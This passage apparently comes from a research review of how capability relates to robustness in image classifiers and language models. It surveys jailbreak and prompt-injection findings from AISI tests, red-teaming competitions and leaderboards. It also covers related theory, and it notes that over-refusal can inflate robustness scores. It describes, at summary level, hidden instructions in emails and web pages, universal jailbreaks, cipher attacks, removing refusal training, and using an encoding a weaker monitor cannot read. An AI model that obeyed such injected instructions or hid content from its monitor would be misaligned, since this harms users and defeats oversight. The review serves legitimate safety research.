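| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
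| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, but the middle three differed little. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit, because each level was tested on different prompts. The prompts for the lowest level had already succeeded against models with more reasoning, while those for the highest had succeeded against models with less.

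Zaremba and colleagues found that, at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on typical cases. They think the model sometimes gets stuck in an unproductive loop. They also found an attack that weakened o1-mini's defence by making it reason less, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main comparison on 12 open reasoning models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. As the limit rose, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of hostile instructions hidden in other text to ignoring about 75%. It kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. For plain harmful requests, more reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

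The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning as well as the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, robustness to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, counting each token of reasoning as an attempt. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of containing something forbidden, the chance that any of them does is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000.

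How much harm this does depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. An attacker who plants hidden instructions usually wants to change what the model finally does, so a model that considers an instruction and then ignores it may have done no harm.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* finds that extra computation helps most after adversarial training. Part of the evidence comes from tests on three versions of one model that processes images and text. The test images came from attacks built against other models, and each version classified them either directly or after reasoning step by step.

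| Adversarial training | Clean images, direct | Clean images, with reasoning | Attacked images, direct | Attacked images, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Without adversarial training, reasoning added 12.5 points on clean images but only 6.5 on attacked ones. With heavy adversarial training, it added about the same on both. The test used only 200 images, so the difference between gains of 6.5 and 11 points amounts to nine images. A test with direct PGD attacks, in which the extra computation came from repeating a defensive part of the prompt, gives clearer evidence. Five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps needed to fool the model with heavy adversarial training from 25.4 to 63.2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the version without it. Heavy adversarial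 training also lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.5 points when the model answered directly.

### Changing safety training at nearly fixed capability

The fine-tuning that Panfilov and colleagues used to create their attackers is also an experiment on safety training. It shows that a model's willingness to answer harmful requests can change greatly while its general knowledge stays almost the same. The researchers trained each of 21 models on about 1,500 examples of harmful replies and then on ordinary instructions, except for the smallest Llama model, which needed only the ordinary instructions. They adjusted the training until the models complied with most plain HarmBench requests, and no model's MMLU-Pro score changed by more than four percentage points.

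Other abilities changed more. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the unlocked versions of two Qwen2.5 models scored 18 points lower than the originals. The experiment also removes safety training, so it doesn't show that developers can add it with as little loss of capability.

Adversarial training provides evidence in the other direction. It made Howe and colleagues' classifiers much more robust with little change in clean accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues used it on Mistral 7B, a chat model, which also became much more robust with a modest loss of general ability. Neither result measures all the harm a defence can do to a chat model. Clean accuracy reflects most of the harm to a spam classifier, which cannot refuse. But a chat model can also become more robust by refusing too many requests, and a benchmark of mathematics or exam questions would hardly detect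 this.

Panfilov and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat models were among the most robust for their capability, but also note that these models sometimes reject harmless requests. Their high robustness may therefore come partly from excessive caution. Detecting this requires giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it refuses before and after the defence is added.

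Filters make the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness even clearer. Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: screening the request, adding safety instructions to the system prompt, retraining the model, intervening while it writes, or checking the finished reply. A filter on requests or replies leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If it lets every benchmark question through, the model's capability score won't change, no matter how many legitimate requests on sensitive subjects the filter blocks.

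## Tests of deployed language models by governments and public competitions

Skilled attackers of a commercial AI system can change their approach after each failed attempt, and they often face filters and monitoring as well as the model's safety training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems since late 2023 and tests safeguards with the top AI companies. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

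### Expert time to break a system

In every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on that system across a range of harmful requests. The answers it extracted this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Finding such an attack has become much harder for some systems. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one required a new attack and more than 7 hours, about 40 times the effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, gives rough times for two other comparisons.

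| What differed | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of request to one model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The last row is the most informative about capability because it compares two kinds of request to the same model. One kind took about 30 times as long as the other, even though the model's capability was the same. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defending against a narrow set of requests. The subject of the requests may also explain part of it, since AISI notes that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking ordinary work.

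The other two rows compare different systems, which AISI does not name. Their capabilities may differ along with their defences, so the times can't be used to tell which mattered more. Luck can also affect how long a single search by one team takes. Davies says that his team developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences got better, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much the defences improved.

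Panfilov and colleagues predicted that human attackers would become less effective as models overtook them in capability. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours fits that prediction, but AISI attributes it to extra layers of protection, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Davies recalls that some people expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough to refuse on their own, but has not seen evidence that this is the main cause of the improvement.

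Greater capability can even help an attacker. AISI gives the example of a strong model monitored by a weaker one. If the attacker and the strong model communicate in a language or encoding that the monitor does not understand, the monitor misses the harmful content. Improving the model without improving the monitor makes such a system less secure.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

AISI's claim about capability rests partly on a public competition that it sponsored in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

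The models worked as agents that could use tools such as a calendar or a database of patient records. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job and a set of rules, and the participant tried to make the agent break a rule. The scenarios used the companies' real models with simulated tools and data. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They saw the results immediately, so they could refine an attack that nearly worked.

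In direct attacks, which succeeded 5.7% of the time, participants talked to the agent themselves. In indirect prompt injections, which succeeded 27.1% of the time, they hid instructions in material that the agent read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. An indirect injection is not quite a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the user has asked for nothing harmful and the agent fails by following the attacker's instructions.

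Participants broke every model in every scenario. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). Zou and colleagues report a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, and one session can include many attempts. Some successes exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, one participant satisfied a judge that was checking for French text by getting the agent to repeat a single word.

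### What an R² of 0.097 means

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack per scenario made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario made most models break them in nearly all scenarios. AISI compared each model's average result on the selected attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

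An R² of 0.097 means that differences in GPQA scores account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, which gives

$$|r|=\sqrt{0.097}\approx 0.31$$

R² does not show whether more capable models are more or less robust, because squaring removes the sign. Davies says more capable models tended to be slightly better protected, so the correlation between capability and robustness is about +0.31.

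AISI does not say how many models it used to calculate this figure. If it used all 19, the method applied earlier to the HarmBench correlations gives a 95% interval from about −0.17 to +0.67, which is consistent with anything from a weak negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. AISI's description, "minimal correlation", fairly summarizes the estimate but omits this uncertainty.

The figure also comes from replayed attacks. People adapted the attacks to particular models during the competition, and a fixed collection of them was then tested on the 19 models. For most pairs of attack and model, this is a transfer test like those in HarmBench, but with attacks refined against much newer systems. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were not in the competition, so none of the attacks were developed against them. This may have made them look more robust than they were.

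### Size, release date and reasoning

Zou and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in robustness despite having comparable capabilities. GPT-4.5 is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it isn't proportionally more robust. They plotted attack success rates against release dates and found little or no trend.

Letting a model reason for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and o3-mini hardly any more robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only Gemini model in the test that reasoned before answering, was no more robust than the others. The Claude and o3-mini results are more useful because they compare different amounts of reasoning in the same model. They are consistent with Zaremba and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning gave little protection against an attacker who could adapt to each refusal.

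The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on capability. Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, and pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ in training as well as size. These results show that a larger or newer model is not reliably safer, but they cannot isolate the effect of size.

### The follow-up competition

Gray Swan AI held another competition in late 2025, limited to indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The models acted as agents that used tools such as email, wrote software, or operated a computer through screenshots.

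Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of breaking Opus 4.5 and about 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the chance varied widely by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

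An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. The second condition widened the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message showed no sign of it in roughly half of those cases. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions met the second condition, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable by the official measure and about 8 times as vulnerable if only the action counts.

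Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success, which means a correlation of +0.31 between capability and robustness. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), and with 13 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to +0.74. The match with the 2025 figure is partly luck, because both intervals are wide. But this correlation uses success rates from the live competition, where people could adapt to each model, so it is better evidence about adaptive attacks than the 0.097 figure.

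Within some model families, the more capable models were also more robust. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the largest. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. Differences between families were larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more to robustness than its capability does.

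The last comparison is inexact because Kimi K2 cannot process images and so skipped the screenshot scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 16.2%. Gemini's rate on tool use alone was 8.9%, and it would have ranked as the most vulnerable model even without the screenshot scenarios.

Some of the capability scores may also be too high for the versions of the models that people attacked. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in ten of the 13 models, to be fair to models without it, but took the GPQA scores from separate published evaluations, where those ten models may have used it.

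### Live attacks and replayed attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, which ranked them differently from the live competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the live competition, but replayed attacks succeeded more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%.

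Replay results depend heavily on which model the attacks originally broke. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that helped with the analysis, highlights the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A collection made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make every strong model look nearly safe, so it is poorly suited to comparing strong models.

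This also affects comparisons between model generations. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had not been in the competition, so participants had not searched for its particular weaknesses.

Live competition results are distorted because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Models that joined late also faced attackers who already had working methods, which Zou and colleagues think may have raised the success rate against o3 in the 2025 competition. In the follow-up, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The ranking of the models also stayed largely stable, so uneven effort probably does not explain the main differences between them.

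### Filters and other defences outside the model

Some companies filter their models' inputs and outputs by default, and Dziemian and colleagues asked them to turn those filters off for the follow-up competition. This made the comparison between models cleaner, but it left out a defence that real attackers would meet. AISI's expert tests include such defences, which is one reason why its figure of 7 hours of expert work can't be compared directly with the competition's success rate of 0.5%.

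Filters can protect a product without changing the model's capability score, so a difference in robustness between two products may come entirely from outside the models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can disable its outside monitors and cheaply remove its trained refusals, however capable the model is. Davies saw much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change.

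Newer results show similarly large gaps between leading products. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. The nonprofit used software that automatically combined known techniques, and tested requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. The software found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

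FAR.AI attributes the difference to more than a year of investment in layered defences. Four models, all from leading developers, are too few to show whether this investment or capability explains the difference. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much results can depend on the attacker. OpenAI describes the model family as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported in its July 2026 safety document that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours, though the testers had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack. FAR.AI's automated search later that month found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because the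 testers had different skills and access, and OpenAI may have fixed weaknesses in between. Either result alone would give a misleading impression of the product's security.

AISI had not listed a second edition of its trends report by late November 2026. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such techniques replace hours of expert work, the time a person needs to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure of how secure a system is.

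Companies do not yet publish prompt injection results that are comparable enough to calculate a correlation between robustness and capability across models. VentureBeat compared what four companies report. Anthropic gives results for four settings, some of them after repeated attempts, and OpenAI gives a single score for one setting. Meta uses an academic benchmark, and Google publishes no prompt injection test.

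More comparable data may follow. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists five further rounds of the injection competition between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public contest against production agents, meaning models together with the software that companies deploy around them, which comes closer to testing what customers use.

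### Agreement with the benchmark correlations

Capability and robustness correlated positively in both competitions, as they did in the rough estimate of +0.43 from the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested. In *Safetywashing*, by contrast, more capable chat models resisted HarmBench's jailbreaks slightly less well. Combining the two competition results, and again assuming 19 models for AISI's figure, gives a correlation of +0.31, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to +0.61. This interval includes zero, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same few developers appear in both competitions.

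The samples differ in almost every respect, so a change of sign between them is weak evidence that the relation itself has changed. The competitions mostly test newer, closed models, and their agents can fail by obeying hidden instructions as well as by answering harmful requests. Both kinds of study are evidence against a correlation as strong as the +0.91 among robust ImageNet classifiers.

The companies with the most money and staff can both build more capable models and do more safety work. This would make capable models more robust on average even if capability had no effect, so a positive correlation of +0.31 would not show that capability protects models. AISI found that one model took 10 minutes or 5 hours to break, depending on the request. That is better evidence about capability's effect than either correlation, although it comes from a single unnamed model.

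Comparable evidence for image classifiers is scarce. RobustBench and similar studies do not measure how long a skilled person would need to fool a complete commercial vision system. The follow-up competition included screenshot scenarios, but attackers in these placed written instructions in parts of a page such as advertisements and sidebars. The scenarios therefore tested whether the agent would obey the text and did not test whether it would mistake one object for another.

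## Why the correlations differ

Studies of image classifiers differ from studies of chat models in how they score an attack, how developers trained the models, what the task requires and what the attacker can change. Each difference could affect the correlation with capability, and more than one probably does. Existing results allow a rough test of most of these explanations.

### How each score depends on capability

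A better classifier starts a robustness test with an advantage, but a better chat model can start with a disadvantage. A classifier can only keep a correct answer under attack if it had one to begin with, so robust accuracy is the product of two rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{survival rate}$$

The survival rate is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. In a hypothetical model with a 50% survival rate, raising clean accuracy from 60% to 80% raises robust accuracy from 30% to 40%. The survival rate would have to fall to 37.5% to cancel the gain.

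A jailbreak score can work the other way:

$$\text{safety score}=1-\text{chance of complying}\times\text{chance that the answer is good enough to count as harmful}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model complies half the time. If the chance that it gives a good enough answer when it complies rises from 40% to 90%, the safety score falls from 80% to 55%, even though the model complies no more often. To keep the score at 80%, it would have to comply only about 22% of the time.

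For images, robust accuracy is exactly clean accuracy multiplied by the survival rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. This explains a large part of the correlation but not all of it. In the ImageNet scaling runs of Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), clean accuracy rose from 73.4% in the first run to 83.3% in the last, and the survival rate rose from 72% to 82%. Each change multiplied robust accuracy by about 1.13, so clean accuracy accounts for about half of the gain. Hesse and colleagues divided out clean accuracy and still found a positive correlation across 326 models. Higher clean accuracy barely raises the robust accuracy of a classifier with ordinary training, because a strong attack reduces its survival rate to almost zero.

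For language models, the size of the effect depends on the judge. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench's judge to keep competence out of the score, and for most behaviours any clear attempt counts as a success. The second factor should then be close to 1 for every model that complies. Some competence still matters, because the criteria exclude vague or very short answers and require actual code when code is requested. A very weak model can fail to meet them even when it tries to comply, but a model that already writes coherent paragraphs and plausible programs gains little from being more capable. The effect should therefore be concentrated among the weakest models, which fits the strongly negative correlations among base models.

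Copyright requests are the exception, because the model has to output the protected text. They make up 80 of the 320 text behaviours in HarmBench's test set. If success on them rose from 0% to 20% as models improved, the overall safety score would drop by five points even if the models were no more willing to comply.

Other judges count competence in full. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores both willingness and capability. Its formula, as Nguyen and colleagues give it, has the same two factors:

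$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer rated 2 on both scores 0.25, and one rated 4 on both scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, so when two models both answer a request, one answer can count as a success and the other as a failure.

Switching judges changes a correlation only if it changes the order of the models, and in their data it mostly does not. The table shows their results for each model, averaged over all eight attacks.

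| Model | No refusal phrase | Trained harm classifier | Specific and convincing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

The models' overall order of vulnerability is the same under all three judges, although the success rates differ up to fivefold. The order can change for individual attacks. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on Qwen3-8B 100% of the time under the first judge and 4% under the third, which moved the model from the most vulnerable of the three to nearly the safest. Three models are too few to show how often the order changes.

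*Safetywashing* provides the best evidence that scoring matters. Among the same chat models, capability correlates positively with scores on AdvGLUE, which rewards correct answers, and negatively with resistance to HarmBench's jailbreaks. Both correlations use the same capability scores, so those scores can't explain the difference. But the attacks and tasks also differ, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to scoring.

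### Capability lost under a jailbreak

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse as well as getting it to comply. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes two experiments in which rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced a model's ability to respond to them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives this loss a name and a definition:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the jailbreak succeeds}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}}$$

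The numerator excludes failed jailbreaks so that an attack that often fails isn't mistaken for one that degrades the model's answers. If the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, shrinks as models improve, more capable models will be more dangerous when they comply, even if they are no more likely to comply.

The jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, is smaller for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Anthropic's Claude models on five multiple-choice tests of biology and scientific reasoning. For each jailbreak, it used the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

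The table averages their accuracies over the five tests. Its last column shows the safety score calculated from the jailbroken accuracy as if every model complied half the time, so those scores are illustrative rather than measured.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Accuracy with a jailbreak | Share kept | Safety score at 50% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 67% | 79.6% |
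| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 76% | 74.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 82% | 71.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 88% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 89% | 65.6% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 92% | 61.8% |

(The shares differ slightly from the published losses, which Zhu and colleagues average test by test.)

Jailbroken accuracy nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. About half of the increase comes from better answers in general, and half from the jailbreak reducing accuracy less. If willingness to answer stayed the same, a judge that counted answer quality in full would therefore score safety about 18 points lower in the bottom row than in the top.

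In practice, willingness varies. In the 2025 prompt-injection competition, attacks succeeded less often on Opus 4.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss separately from whether each jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards. Most of their 28 jailbreaks do not defeat current production filters.

How much performance a model loses also depends on the attack. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. GCG inputs reduce performance very little at any capability level, so a loss that shrinks as capability rises can't explain the negative correlation for GCG in *Safetywashing*. It might contribute to the correlation for TAP, which is the most negative of the three among chat models. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings of losses over 90% for TAP and similar attacks. But HarmBench's judge gives little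 weight to the quality of a response, so the contribution is probably small.

The trend has exceptions within these results. On a test about planning DNA cloning, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary experiment with longer research tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. By contrast, an automated attack that searches for text to evade a deployed filter lowered Opus 4.6's performance on the multiple-choice tests by only 2%. That attack got past the filter 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models.

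All of this evidence comes from one model family and from harmless questions used in place of harmful ones. It is more relevant to the harm a successful jailbreak could do than to the HarmBench correlations.

### Differences in training

The robust image classifiers are all trained to keep the right label when an attacker alters the pixels, but the chat models in *Safetywashing* share no such objective. Ren and colleagues treat base models, models trained on human feedback and adversarially trained models as separate classes, each with its own pattern of correlations. On that view, the vision comparison covers one class of model, while the language comparison mixes models with very different amounts of safety training.

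Developers can give a language model an explicit robustness objective. Mazeika and colleagues did so when they trained Mistral 7B against GCG. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\left(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\right)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term lowers the probability of the attacker's desired text t after the attacked input x. The second raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and the third is ordinary training on conversations, which keeps the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the resulting model was more robust to every attack in the study than the version without this training.

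Mazeika and colleagues describe adversarial training in vision as making a network smoother, so that small changes to the input have small effects. In language, it instead restricts what the model may produce, because a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless input. An image classifier should give the same label before and after an attack, whereas a chat model has to answer some requests and refuse others that may look similar.

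A simple model shows how differences in training can set the sign of a correlation. Suppose that robustness is

$$R=\beta K+\gamma T$$

where K is capability and T is the amount of safety training, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between capability and robustness is then

$$\text{corr}(K,R)=\frac{\beta+\gamma\rho}{\sqrt{\beta^2+\gamma^2+2\beta\gamma\rho}}$$

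With invented values of 0.3 for β and 0.9 for γ, capability improves robustness a little and safety training improves it a lot. If more capable models tend to have had less safety training (ρ = −0.6), the correlation between capability and robustness is −0.32. If capability and training are unrelated (ρ = 0), it is +0.32, even though capability has the same effect in both cases. If all the models have had the same training, T doesn't vary, so robustness varies only with K and the correlation is +1.

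In vision, mixing networks with different training budgets was enough to turn a positive correlation negative. Differences in safety training seem to have had a similar effect on the language results. Among the open models of 2023 and 2024, Llama 2 had more safety training than the more capable Mistral 7B. By 2025, several of the most capable models came from companies that had also invested heavily in safeguards, and the estimated correlations were weakly positive.

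Direct experiments support a large γ. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals from 21 models, which changed their exam scores by at most four percentage points. AISI found that breaking one model took 10 minutes for one kind of request and 5 hours for another. The value of β for language models is much less certain. Size made no difference to robustness within HarmBench's model families, but Howe and colleagues found that each larger Qwen2.5 chat model was more robust than the one before. If safety training works better on larger models, the effects of K and T also interact, which the simple sum leaves out.

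### Measurement noise

Jailbreak scores are noisier than robust accuracies, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that the usual test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Differences in set-up add more error. When they ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable configurations, compared with 47% without a system prompt.

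The standard correction for noise gives a sense of how much this could matter:

$$r_{\text{measured}}\approx r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

For measurement noise to reduce a true correlation of +0.91, as among robust ImageNet classifiers, to the +0.31 found in the prompt-injection competitions, only about 12% of the variation in measured scores could reflect real differences between models.

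The noise in these experiments is much smaller than that. The five configurations with a system prompt have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, compared with 18.3 points for the average success rates of the ten models Xu and colleagues tested. Noise of 5.4 points would make up about 9% of the variance and shrink a correlation by about 5%. The system prompts that gave models a personality produced much larger swings in some cases, so the true effect of noise could be larger. But random noise can't turn a strong positive correlation into a reliably negative one. The small number of models is a more serious problem, because it leaves every language correlation with a wide margin of error.

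### Three theorems about classifiers

There are theoretical reasons why accuracy and robustness can conflict and why more data and larger networks help. The best-known results are for simplified classification and regression problems.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Another d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny.

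The average of the weak features has mean ηy and variance 1/d. When η is 3/√d, that mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. The average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time, even though the change is small next to the strong feature's value of ±1.

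The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When p is 95%, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

Resisting the attack lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs because the attack makes some inputs from the two classes indistinguishable. After the attack, an input from class +1 has a correct strong feature and weak features that point to −1. Some unaltered inputs from class −1 look exactly the same because their strong feature is wrong. A classifier that resists the attack has to label all such inputs +1, so it gets the unaltered inputs from class −1 wrong. More data does not help, since the conflict is inherent in the task.

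Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method determines whether a classifier ends up with higher clean accuracy or higher robust accuracy. For a standard linear method, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. Real networks also have high clean accuracy and almost no robustness after ordinary training.

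But the theorem does not imply a negative correlation among robust networks. With p at 95%, a classifier could improve from 80% to 95% on both clean and robust accuracy before the two conflict. The theorem also assumes that no classifier is both robust and nearly perfect, which may not be true for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be a counterexample. In their experiments with few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

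Robustness can also require much more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes whose inputs form round, overlapping clouds in d dimensions. The centres are at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for a classifier with at most 1% error. With an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε, the number of examples n has to be of order

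$$n\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

A rough calculation explains the square root. The classifier estimates θ by averaging n examples, which leaves noise of about σ/√n in each coordinate. On a new input, the correct signal is about d, and the attacker can remove about εdσ/√n of it by pushing every coordinate in the worst direction. The signal is larger than this loss only if n is larger than ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d because σ² is of order √d.

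Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for more data is close to unavoidable. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error of nearly one half, which is barely better than guessing. But the requirement depends on the data. In a second problem, where every feature is either +1 or −1, a simple rounding step reduces the number of examples needed to that of ordinary learning.

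In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a network fitted the training images even under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. One explanation is that robust networks mainly lack training data, in which case adding data should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Later gains from extra data fit this explanation. So does RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, where the two accuracies are clearly correlated only among entries that use extra or synthetic images.

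The third result is about network size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small perturbations have small effects. They proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level σ² must, with high probability, satisfy

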